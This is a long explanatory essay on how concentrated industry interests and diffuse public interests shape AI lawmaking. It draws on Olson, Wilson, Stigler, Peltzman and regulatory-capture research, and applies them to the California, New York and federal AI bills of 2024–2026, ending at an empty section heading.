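# Diffuse public interests and concentrated industry interests in AI lawmaking

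## Why can a small organised group defeat a large majority in lawmaking?

AI safety laws typically offer everyone a small, uncertain benefit and impose a visible cost on a few companies. Political scientists have studied this kind of conflict for most of a century, mainly in disputes over tariffs, farm subsidies, pollution and car safety. They call an interest concentrated when a few people or firms share it and each has enough to gain or lose to make political action worthwhile, and diffuse when so many people share it that each has little reason to act on it alone. Concentrated interests win more often than one would expect from their numbers, and the theories that explain why are also relevant to the fights over AI law in California, New York and Congress from 2024 to 2026.

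Majority support does not guarantee that a law will pass. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter on interest groups, gives the example of background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows. About 80 per cent of Democrats and of Republicans told pollsters that they favoured stronger checks, but Congress rejected the idea several times. The National Rifle Association fought it with campaign contributions and a mass membership that it could turn out to vote. Future victims of gun violence had an interest in stronger checks, but they did not yet know who they were.

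### Olson's logic of collective action

Observers noticed that small organised groups can defeat large majorities before anyone explained why. Giberson's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* traces the observation to a 1935 study of the American tariff revision of 1929–30 by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. He judged that the interests for and against the tariff were roughly equal in size, yet hardly anyone lobbied against it, and wrote that "equal stakes do not produce equal pressures."

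The economist Mancur Olson offered a reason thirty years later in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are perfectly rational and agree completely about what they want. Many social scientists at the time took for granted that such people would, much as one person acts to further his own interest.

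Olson's argument starts with public goods, such as a tariff or a clean-air rule, which he defines as goods that nobody can feasibly keep from the rest of a group once one member has them. In *collective action* (2008), an encyclopedia entry that restates the theory, Olson writes that a farmer gets the higher price a tariff brings whether or not he paid dues to the lobby that won it. His dues are also far too small to decide whether the tariff passes, so he can keep the money and lose nothing. Every other farmer can do the same. Economists call this free riding. The collective action problem is the difficulty of getting people to pay for a shared benefit they would receive anyway.

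Olson argued that a rational farmer would not pay dues to a farm lobby, even if he could see that it would collapse if every farmer withheld them. In a large organisation, losing one member's dues does not noticeably increase anyone else's burden, so nobody else quits because of it, and the farmer knows this. Olson did not expect loyalty or ideology to solve the problem either. A nation state can appeal to patriotism and provides law and order that everyone needs, but no major state in modern history has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, so states have to tax.

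Members of a small group have more reason to pay for lobbying. In an industry of two equal firms, each gets half of whatever its lobbying wins for the industry, which may well be enough to justify paying for some lobbying alone. Each firm also feels the effect of what the other does, so the two have reason to bargain over who pays what. With ten firms, each one's share drops to a tenth. With a million members, it drops to a millionth, and members also have no reason to bargain, because no one member's refusal makes a perceptible difference to any other. Olson added that when members differ in size, the one with the most at stake may pay for some lobbying purely for its own sake, and the smaller ones then benefit without paying. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small", referring to big and small members of the same lobby, not to minorities defeating majorities.

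Some large groups do organise. Olson found that those that last have regularly used "selective incentives", which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Unions have made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations got most of their members by deducting dues from the rebates farmers received from cooperatives and insurance companies. Doctors' and lawyers' associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. People join because of these incentives, and the lobbying is a by-product. Groups without them mostly stay unorganised. Olson's examples were consumers, taxpayers, the unemployed and the poor. The people whom an AI accident might one day hurt are even harder to organise, because they share no workplace or trade and a campaign on their behalf could withhold little from those who do not pay.

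The same reasoning applies to learning what a bill does. A voter who studies it gives up her evening, but her one vote or letter will almost certainly not change the result, so it is sensible of her not to find out. Economists call this rational ignorance, an idea Anthony Downs developed in the 1950s. *No Free Lunch*, an economics textbook, uses it to explain why policies with concentrated benefits and dispersed costs survive even when they do more harm than good overall. Their advocates spend heavily, while the average consumer never looks into the matter. When the costs are concentrated instead, the people who would bear them have a strong reason to inform themselves and resist, and the public gets too little of whatever the policy would have provided.

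Olson's theory assumes that people mostly act in their own interest. He allowed that altruists might organise for a common cause but thought this rarely mattered, at least in economic affairs. He conceded in a footnote that the theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious groups. That is a sizeable exception for AI policy, where some campaign groups depend on donations from people with no commercial stake in the outcome.

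### An example with invented numbers

An imaginary safety law for AI companies in California would be worth $5 to each of 39 million Californians, because it would make a costly accident a little less likely. It would cost five companies $20 million each. None of these figures comes from a real bill. The total benefit would be $195 million and the total cost $100 million, so a legislature that only added up gains and losses would pass the law.

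A company that could defeat the law alone would rationally pay up to $20 million to do so, and the five companies together would pay up to $100 million. A citizen would rationally give at most $5. If one in a hundred Californians gave $5, the 390,000 donors would raise $1.95 million, minus the cost of finding and asking them.

Most would not give even that much, because a rational donor considers how much the gift would change the law's chance of passing. Suppose $1 million of campaigning by either side shifts that chance by ten percentage points.

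| | Stake in the law | Value of a ten-point shift | Worth paying $1 million for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | $20 million | $2 million | Yes, even if the other four pay nothing |
| Five companies together | $100 million | $10 million | Yes |
| One Californian | $5 | 50 cents | No |
| All Californians together | $195 million | $19.5 million | Yes, if they could act as one |

A single $5 gift shifts the odds by 0.00005 of a percentage point. That shift is worth about $98 to Californians as a whole, almost twenty times what it cost, but only one four-hundred-thousandth of a dollar to the donor. Even reading about the law is a bad bargain for her. If she values her time at $20 an hour, fifteen minutes with the text uses up the full $5 that the law would be worth to her.

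The companies have a milder form of the same problem. Each additional million dollars of campaign money presumably buys less than the one before. A company that considers only its own $20 million stake will stop spending once another million raises the chance of winning by less than five percentage points. If all five considered their joint $100 million stake, they would continue until another million raised it by less than one point. Unlike 39 million people, though, five companies can meet and agree to share the cost.

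Real contests can be as lopsided. Giberson mentions a football team that organised a $4 million lobbying campaign for public stadium funding, while opponents raised $20,000.

### Wilson's four kinds of politics

This explanation is incomplete, because legislatures do sometimes act against an organised industry. In the 1960s, Congress passed car safety laws over the objections of well-organised business groups. The political scientist James Q. Wilson used that example against an earlier theory of how policies shape politics, as Gustavsson recounts in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980). Wilson proposed sorting policies by whether their benefits go to many people or few, and whether their costs fall on many or few. He tried this scheme in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* and developed it in a 1980 volume of case studies, according to *The Politics of Regulation*, Contemporary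 Thinkers' short guide to that volume.

Wilson named each of the scheme's four combinations. The examples below come from *The Study of American Government* (Cengage Learning, 2017), the opening chapter of a textbook he wrote with John DiIulio and Meena Bose.

| Kind of politics | Benefits | Costs | Example | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majoritarian | Diffuse | Diffuse | Social Security pensions | Appeals to large blocs of voters; argument over cost and ideology; little part for interest groups |
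| Interest-group | Concentrated | Concentrated | A duty on firms to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure | Unions and employers both organise; neither dominates for good; they keep reopening the terms, often in court |
| Client | Concentrated | Diffuse | Farm price supports | The beneficiaries lobby and keep the matter quiet; those who pay hardly notice |
| Entrepreneurial | Diffuse | Concentrated | Safety and pollution rules for cars | The industry resists and many bills fail; supporters need publicity and a moral case against a visible culprit |

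The last two rows follow Olson's logic. The organised side wants the policy in client politics and wants to stop it in entrepreneurial politics. Wilson thought the distribution of costs and benefits shapes which coalitions form, but that either side may still lose. DiIulio recalls in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* that Wilson also resisted the idea of inevitable regulatory capture, in which agencies always end up serving the industries they regulate.

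Wilson's categories rest on perceived costs and benefits, which can differ from the real ones. In an example from Cengage Learning's chapter, people may believe that manufacturers pay for emissions controls on cars, when in fact buyers pay through higher prices and poorer performance. As long as people believe this, the politics are entrepreneurial. If they come to think that drivers pay, the politics change. This gives both sides reason to argue about who pays, and an industry facing a new rule will usually try to show that its customers or workers will bear the cost. Opinions about who deserves to benefit also change. Tobacco growers once received support simply as farmers, but after people began to worry about smoking, their price supports became harder to defend in Congress. With a new technology, even experts may not know who will bear the costs and who will benefit. The legal scholar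 Peter Schuck raised this difficulty soon after the 1980 book came out, as DeLong noted in *Models of Regulation* (1982).

In entrepreneurial politics, a legislator, campaigner or official (the "policy entrepreneur") puts time and reputation into winning a policy for people who are not organised. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of Henry Waxman, a member of Congress who campaigned for people with rare diseases. Drug companies had no reason to develop treatments for so few buyers, and the patients had seldom organised. Waxman and others helped them organise, and Congress then passed legislation to support "orphan drugs".

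By Olson's reasoning, it is a little odd that such entrepreneurs exist, since they too could wait for somebody else to do the work. They probably act because they benefit personally. A politician who leads the fight gets publicity and perhaps a higher office, as well as the policy that every voter gets. In Gustavsson's summary of Wilson, legislators have much to win and little to lose by drawing public attention to such an issue. This incentive also affects the bills. Supporters tend to build their case around an evil they can blame on a company or industry, and they are slow to compromise because that would weaken the moral appeal that won them their following.

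A shocking event can draw attention to a problem that the entrepreneur would otherwise have to publicise. Most legislators gave little thought to toxic waste until the Love Canal dump near Buffalo, New York, leaked into people's backyards in the late 1970s. In 1980 Congress created the Superfund clean-up programme and paid for it with special taxes on oil and chemical companies, which until then had received tax breaks. But public attention fades, and opponents can often wait until it does. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* recommends that they delay, preferably by calling for more study.

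Requiring frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to publish their safety plans is an example of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. If the plans work, everyone is slightly safer, but nobody will ever know that the plans saved them in particular from harm. The cost of writing the plans and defending them in public, and possibly in court, falls on a few firms that can estimate it. By Olson's logic, those firms have the advantage unless somebody takes up the public's side.

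A federal ban on state AI laws looks like client politics. Such a ban is a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. AI companies would gain directly because they would no longer have to follow different rules in different states. Residents would lose protections or never receive them, and most don't know that these protections exist. According to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, supporters of client policies do best when they act quickly and avoid attention, for example by burying a proposal in a large bill about something else. But the label fits only while the people who would lose are scattered and unaware. State legislators whose own statutes would disappear have a concentrated stake and are aware of it.

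### Where a bill can die

American lawmaking gives an organised opponent many chances to stop a bill. At each veto point, such as a committee or a governor's desk, one actor can block it. The separation of powers creates more of these points, and James Q. Wilson, in "The Rise of the Bureaucratic State" (1975), blamed it for the difficulty of overcoming "objections and contrary interests" to any new programme.

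In California, a bill begins in the Assembly or the Senate. It must clear at least one policy committee and then, if it would cost the state money, the appropriations committee, which can shelve it with little explanation. If the full house passes it, the bill goes through the same steps in the other house. If the second house changes the text, the first must agree to the changes. The governor can then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house and almost never happens.

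Congress works in much the same way, with committees and floor votes in two chambers and party leaders who largely decide which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 senators must also agree to end debate on most bills before the chamber can vote on them. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president may veto it, though two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto.

Supporters of a bill have to win at every one of these stages, while opponents need to win only once. This helps AI companies when they want to stop a safety bill in Sacramento, but it works against them when they want Congress to ban state AI laws, because 41 senators are then enough to block the bill.

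## When does regulation serve the companies it regulates?

A safety bill that gets past every veto point still needs officials to fill in the details and enforce it. By then most voters have lost interest, but the companies are still involved. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. Both critics of the AI industry and opponents of AI safety laws allege capture. The critics say that companies have persuaded governments to leave them alone. The opponents say that the biggest companies want safety laws because they can bear costs that would put a small rival out of business.

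### From Bernstein to Stigler

The classic account of how agencies lose their independence is *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), in which the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that American regulatory commissions go through a life cycle of gestation, youth, maturity and old age. Melnick retells it in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), an essay on environmental law. Public anger about railroads, trusts or impure food leads politicians to create a commission, which starts out in a crusading spirit. Then the public and the politicians lose interest. Without political support, the commission falls back on settled procedures, avoids conflict and tries to stay on good terms with the firms it deals with every day. In Bernstein's account, the period of maturity ends with "the commission's surrender to the regulated". Melnick's examples are the Interstate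 Commerce Commission, which began as a regulator of railroads, and the Federal Communications Commission.

Nobody has to plan this outcome in Bernstein's account, but the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation. As a rule, he wrote, it is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can coerce people, which no company may do, and an industry can profit from that power by asking for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) or fixed prices.

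A cash subsidy is less attractive to an industry when newcomers can claim a share of it. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at $5 billion a year or more, and thought refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to share it with every new refinery. He therefore proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. This part of Stigler's theory is behind the suspicion that large AI companies favour regulation to keep out small ones.

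Stigler tested his approach on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits where trucks competed with them, mainly on short hauls, while farmers with trucks wanted high ones. Across 48 states, limits for four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, the average rail haul was longer and more of the highways had good surfaces. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits. The highway result also fits a public-interest explanation, since heavy trucks do less damage to good roads, so Stigler's evidence does not show industries getting their way unopposed.

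Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the special taxes on whiskey. He also saw limits on what an industry can get from regulation. Small firms, for example, have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, while the largest could import only 3.8 per cent.

### Peltzman's model

In Stigler's model, groups bid for the politician's favour and one of them wins. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, asked how far a politician who wants votes would go to please the winner. He wrote the politician's support as

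M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here M is the politician's majority, meaning votes gained minus votes lost. N is the number of potential voters and n the number who benefit from the policy, so N − n people pay for it. The net probability that a beneficiary supports the politician is f, and the net probability that a payer opposes him is h. People who know nothing about the policy add nothing to either, because they stay at home or vote at random.

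Both probabilities depend on money. A beneficiary is more likely to give support if the net gain per head, g, is larger:

g = (T − K − C(n)) / n

T is the amount the policy transfers to the beneficiaries. K is what they spend on campaigns and lobbying to reduce opposition, and C(n) is the cost of organising n people. The money comes from the N − n payers, so T = t·B·(N − n), where B is each payer's wealth and t is the rate at which the policy taxes it. A higher price counts as a tax. Opposition, h, rises with t and falls with z = K / (N − n), the amount spent on persuading each payer.

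Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy benefits 10,000 people in an electorate of one million. Half of them reward the politician, and 4 in every 1,000 of the others punish him. He gains 5,000 votes and loses 3,960, so M is 1,040 and he benefits from the policy even though it makes 99 per cent of voters worse off. If 10 in every 1,000 of those voters punish him, he loses 9,900 votes and M falls to −4,900. A campaigner against the policy would need to rouse only slightly more than 5 in every 1,000 of them to make M negative.

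Peltzman then applied the idea to an industry whose price, p, the government controls. Support falls as the price rises and grows with the industry's profits, π. The politician's best price satisfies

−M_p = M_π · (dπ/dp)

M_p, which is negative, is the change in support when the price rises by a dollar and profits stay the same. M_π is the change in support when profits rise by a dollar, and dπ/dp is the change in profits when the price rises by a dollar. So at the best price, the votes lost by raising the price slightly would equal the votes won through the extra profit.

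A politician who wants support from both the industry and consumers will not set the price that the industry would choose for itself. Profits peak at that price, so a small cut costs the industry almost nothing but still pleases consumers. Peltzman concluded by the same reasoning that a politician will protect consumers completely only if additional profits would win him no support.

The table shows this for an imaginary product that costs $10 to make and sells (30 − p) million units at a price of p dollars. Each $1 million of profit wins the politician 1,000 votes, and each dollar the price rises above $10 loses him 8,000.

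| Price | Industry profit | Votes won | Votes lost | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $13 | $51 million | 51,000 | 24,000 | 27,000 |
| $16 | $84 million | 84,000 | 48,000 | 36,000 |
| $18 | $96 million | 96,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| $20 | $100 million | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |

The industry wants a price of $20 and consumers want $10, but the politician does best at $16. If a campaign makes consumers twice as sensitive, so that each dollar loses him 16,000 votes, his best price falls to $12 and the industry's profit falls to $36 million. In an AI safety law, the leniency of the rules takes the place of the price. Under this model, diluted rules should be more common than either strict rules or none, and public pressure should change how diluted they are.

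Peltzman also expected politicians to exploit differences among consumers and among producers, so that some consumers get a subsidised price and some producers lose. He noticed that new regulation had often come to fast-growing industries, such as electricity and telephones early in the twentieth century and trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s. If he was right that growing industries attract regulation because they produce more wealth for politicians to redistribute, AI would attract it now even if nobody thought AI dangerous.

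### Wilson's objection and a test for capture

Wilson agreed that capture happens, and his own scheme predicts it in client politics. But in the 1980 volume he argued that economic self-interest could not by itself explain all regulation. It fits badly with entrepreneurial politics, such as the car safety laws, and with the deregulation of the airlines in 1978. Deregulation removed the protection from new rivals that Stigler had described, and most of the large airlines opposed it. Wilson also thought that agency staff want more than to avoid trouble. Some hope for a political career and others for the respect of fellow lawyers, engineers or economists, and either group may gain by being tough on an industry.

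Environmental law shows that regulators do not always come to serve the companies they regulate. Melnick points out that the reformers of the 1960s and 1970s knew the theory of capture and wrote their statutes to prevent it, with detailed rules, strict deadlines and a right for citizens to sue. Several studies found that the Environmental Protection Agency remained adversarial and that its rules became stricter over time. Melnick considers the models of Olson and Bernstein "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete".

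If capture is not inevitable, anyone who alleges it needs evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a demanding standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). The accuser must first say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute. She must then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, that the industry intended this shift, and that its actions were effective enough to have plausibly caused at least part of it. Industry support for a rule is not enough to show capture, since the rule may also serve the public. Heavy lobbying is not enough either if it fails.

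Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under strong capture, industry influence has done so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new system. Under weak capture, the influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress eventually abolished, is a plausible case of strong capture. A law that makes AI companies publish safety plans but lets them leave out the awkward parts would more likely be a case of weak capture, so the sensible response would be to repair it.

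### Evidence from AI policy

Researchers have so far studied how AI companies try to influence policy more than what the companies achieve. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts in January and February 2024. California's legislature had not yet voted on SB 1047, so the results show what experts thought at the start of the American fights over AI legislation. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table lists the channels of influence they named most often.

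| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems and remedies officials discuss, for example by warning that rules would hand victory to China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials privately, at dinners and at briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Money and access to computing power affect what university researchers study |
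| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold facts about their models and publicise flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage |

Most of the interviewees who discussed outcomes were worried about weak rules or no rules. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Most interviewees also did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time. They disagreed about what the public interest was, naming 14 different goals for regulation, which shows how hard it is to satisfy the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test for AI. The sample was small and the researchers picked it partly for convenience. The counts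 measure what these experts believed, not how much influence each channel gave companies.

Counting cases in the news has a different weakness, because the totals can depend heavily on who picks the articles. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They took 25 articles from a collection on the subject that experts had compiled and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the experts' articles but only 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they agreed exactly on the mechanisms in only 21 of them. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and do not try to measure how much capture has occurred.

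Companies may influence lawmaking through safety research. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine six technologies that companies present as protective. They argue that encryption, decentralised training and synthetic data can help a company avoid existing laws, while open-source releases, evaluations and alignment techniques can influence future ones. Their best example is evaluations, which test what a model can do. Companies treat these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a dangerous level. But when governments consider binding rules, some of the same companies call the science of evaluation "nascent", as OpenAI did in a 2023 submission and Anthropic did in its 2024 letter on SB 1047.

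Both claims could be honest. A test may be good enough to guide a company that can revise its policy next month but too crude to write into a statute. Yew and Judge identify a way capture could happen. They do not say that the technologies fail to protect anyone, and they do not measure whether the argument changed any rule. Anthropic's later support for SB 53 complicates their account, because the law turned the voluntary safety plan into a legal duty for the largest developers. The law did adopt a format the companies had invented, as Yew and Judge would expect.

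A third worry is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can produce. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the written comments that US agencies invite on proposed rules and requests for information. They collected comments from 40 consultations on AI by 10 federal agencies. They removed short comments, duplicates from mass campaigns and unreadable files, then used a language model to extract the evidence cited in each of the remaining 2,664 comments.

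Individual companies cited less evidence than most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. About half of the companies' comments cited their own work, a share that did not differ reliably from that of other groups. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

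Counting citations does not show whose comments changed a rule, and earlier research reviewed by Tran and colleagues found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Trade associations also speak for companies, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' own rate, so some of the industry's evidence probably reaches agencies through them. Still, the result fits the earlier interviews by Wei and colleagues, of which only one mentioned flooding officials with information and nine mentioned companies controlling what officials find out. A company that knows far more about its models than the agency does may gain more by disclosing little than by submitting a lot of information.

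### Do safety rules protect large companies from small ones?

The charge that large companies are behind AI safety laws relies on two ideas about how regulation affects competition. One is the economist Bruce Yandle's "Baptists and bootleggers". Baptists have moral reasons for wanting a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, and bootleggers want the ban because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supply the public argument. Melnick gives a real case from the Clean Air Act of 1977, when environmentalists joined with eastern producers of dirty coal to require "scrubbers", equipment that cleans power-station smoke. The requirement kept the dirty coal in demand, and was worse for both the economy and the environment than obvious alternatives.

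The other idea comes from Robert Leone's *Who Profits* (1986). Leone pointed out that a rule rarely hurts all the firms in an industry equally, so a firm can gain from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a safety law requires $2 million a year of paperwork and testing. That is 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 4 per cent for one with $50 million. The large company might consider the expense worthwhile if the small one left the market as a result.

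The suspicion became famous after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when necessary. In Stigler's terms, licensing is a direct form of control over entry, and OpenAI was the market leader. But Altman also told the senators that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, so if the 2023 proposal was an attempt to acquire regulation, OpenAI did not pursue it for long.

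David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53. Responding on X to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of advanced AI, Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was to blame for a wave of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He added that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard.

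Amodei's point about revenue is the strongest evidence against the charge, because it removes the cost difference in the imaginary example. Under SB 53, only developers above the revenue threshold have to write and publish a full safety plan, although smaller developers of frontier models have some lighter duties. The final version of New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue figure. SB 1047 instead covered new models that cost at least $100 million to train. A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would fall far below all of these thresholds.

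Exemptions can cover fewer companies over time, however. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a threshold defined by the characteristics of today's best models will cover many more models in a few years, including those of firms that may struggle to comply. This is a fair criticism of thresholds based on computing power, but it applies much less to a $500 million revenue threshold, because cheaper chips do not by themselves raise a small company's sales to that level. Ball favours regulating companies rather than models, partly for this reason.

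A law might also hurt start-ups that it does not cover. If it made a large company reluctant to release its model for anyone to download, small firms that build on such models could have fewer to use. This was a common complaint about SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for some harms caused by altered copies of their models. The complaint applies less to SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

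The behaviour of the other large companies is also hard to reconcile with the charge. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that large parts of the tech industry fought SB 1047 as hard as they could, even though the bill was narrow. Investors and executives from the industry have since paid for election campaigns against supporters of such rules. Ball, who criticised SB 1047 himself, writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" in recent decades to lobby for rules that shut out competitors. A company may still oppose a law that would give it an advantage over its rivals, because it may prefer no rule to one that hurts them slightly more. But the opposition makes it difficult to believe that the industry as a whole was trying to get these laws passed.

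Regulation can still favor some large companies over other large ones. A company that already publishes a safety plan has little extra work to do when the law requires one, while a large rival without a plan has to develop it. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies may want their existing practices written into law for this reason. Anthropic had published such a policy in 2023, so it probably found SB 53 easier to comply with than some competitors did. It would have had this advantage whether or not its fears about AI were sincere.

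By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks had evidence that Anthropic had acted, since it openly supported the bill. But he did not show that the law moved policy away from the public interest, and most of the industry did not want the shift that did occur. As Melnick notes, bootleggers are usually the junior partners in the coalition, and a firm that eventually gains from a rule was not necessarily responsible for it.

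### Who else would lobby an AI regulator?

Lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and banks also have a concentrated interest in AI regulation, because AI threatens their income. They include some of the best-organised groups in American politics. Ball argues that a central AI regulator would give all of them one place to apply pressure. They could ask it, for instance, to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with that profession's work.

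He had worked through an example in his newsletter during the fight over SB 1047. Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024) imagines an official at the Frontier Model Division, the agency that an early version of the bill would have created to guard against AI catastrophes. No catastrophe arrives, and the official has little to do. Meanwhile, parents start using AI to teach their children at home, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions ask politicians to act. The division has no authority over education, but it oversees the models the parents are using. So it reexamines the developers' safety paperwork, perhaps starts a lawsuit, and receives a larger budget the following year.

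Outsiders would win and the regulated industry would lose, so this would not be regulatory capture in the sense used here. In Wilson's scheme, it would turn entrepreneurial politics into interest-group politics, with organised professions opposing AI companies. Each step in Ball's story is plausible, but he offers it as a thought experiment. He also accepts that the professions could take their demands straight to a legislature. A reader commenting on the essay objected that without an agency, politicians might react to a scandal by passing a broader and worse law.

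The danger depends on how much power the regulator has. California's legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division before the final vote on SB 1047, and SB 53 gave no agency the power to approve or block a model. An outside lobby therefore has little regulatory power to capture, but the state can also do little to stop a dangerous release. The federal government has moved closer to the kind of checkpoint that worries Ball. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration discussed reviving government review of powerful models before their release, an idea its own officials had once mocked. It also considered a working group of officials and technology executives to examine how oversight might work, which would give the companies a say in the design of their own review.

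## How have campaigners beaten organised industries before?

By Olson's logic, organised industries start with an advantage in lawmaking, but they sometimes lose. In the 1960s and 1970s Congress tightened the rules for drugs, cars and air pollution despite strong opposition, and in 1986 it abolished tax breaks that companies had defended for years. The campaigners found ways to make legislators act without persuading most of the people who would benefit to join a lobby.

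### The threat of rousing the public

The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold explained many of these laws by what legislators fear. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), he argued that members of Congress worry both about people who follow an issue and about the inattentive public, voters who have a view on the issue but don't follow it, and whom someone might rouse. "Legislators ignore inattentive publics at their peril," he wrote in a passage that Melnick quotes.

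According to Wikisum's *Arnold*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, four things make voters more likely to start paying attention to a decision: its effect on them is large compared with what they are used to, the effect comes soon after the decision, the people affected live near one another, and an "instigator", an articulate person, complains in public.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that voting against a safety bill brings a senator industry donations worth 10,000 votes at the next election. There is a one-in-five chance that a campaigner will publicise what he did and lose him 100,000 votes. On average, opposing the bill gains him 10,000 votes and loses him 20,000, so he should support it, even though his opposition would go unnoticed four times out of five. Voters only have to hear, at the right moment, that their senator voted against safer cars, and they can do that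 without organising or studying anything.

Ralph Nader became the model of an instigator. In the early 1960s American carmakers blamed accidents on drivers and bad roads, and the federal government left vehicle safety to the states. Road accidents killed 49,000 people in 1965. In March of that year, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on traffic safety, as the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022) recounts. His subcommittee took on Nader, a young lawyer, as an unpaid consultant. In November Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused manufacturers of putting style before safety and singled out General Motors' Corvair.

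The book sold steadily but not spectacularly until General Motors made Nader famous. The company had hired a private detective, through a law firm, to investigate him. *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold*, a 1966 news report in *Time*, put the cost at $6,700. The detective and his agents contacted almost 60 of Nader's friends and relatives and asked why he was still unmarried. In February 1966, after Nader had testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a police officer told them to leave. Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021) describes how Senator Ribicoff's chief counsel heard the news and told him that a strong safety bill was virtually certain to pass. On 22 March the president of General Motors apologised at a hearing on national television.

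The scandal probably made the law stricter, though it did not put the subject before Congress. President Johnson had proposed a safety bill on 2 March, a week before General Motors admitted to the investigation. His bill gave the Secretary of Commerce only "discretionary" authority over safety standards, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Ribicoff wanted mandatory standards. The Senate Commerce Committee agreed, despite the industry's opposition, and set a first deadline of January 1967. The Senate passed the bill by 76 votes to 0, and the House approved the final version by 365 to 0. Nader told the Academy of Achievement that the spying had outraged some members of Congress and helped the legislation.

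Few campaigners will face an opponent as clumsy as General Motors, but Arnold thought Nader's method worked without one. Instead of organising consumers, which would have been nearly impossible, Nader labelled votes in Congress as for or against them. Reporters repeated the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. After he had roused the public several times, the label alone worried some legislators. Environmental groups copied him by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" list of the members with the worst records.

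The method depends on voters being able to connect a result with a particular legislator's vote. Party leaders can prevent this by hiding an unpopular measure in a large bill. The method also depends on media coverage. At a conference Melnick attended, a lobbyist for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said his side won when the media paid attention and lost when issues were highly technical or when negotiators settled them in private.

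### Politicians competing for credit

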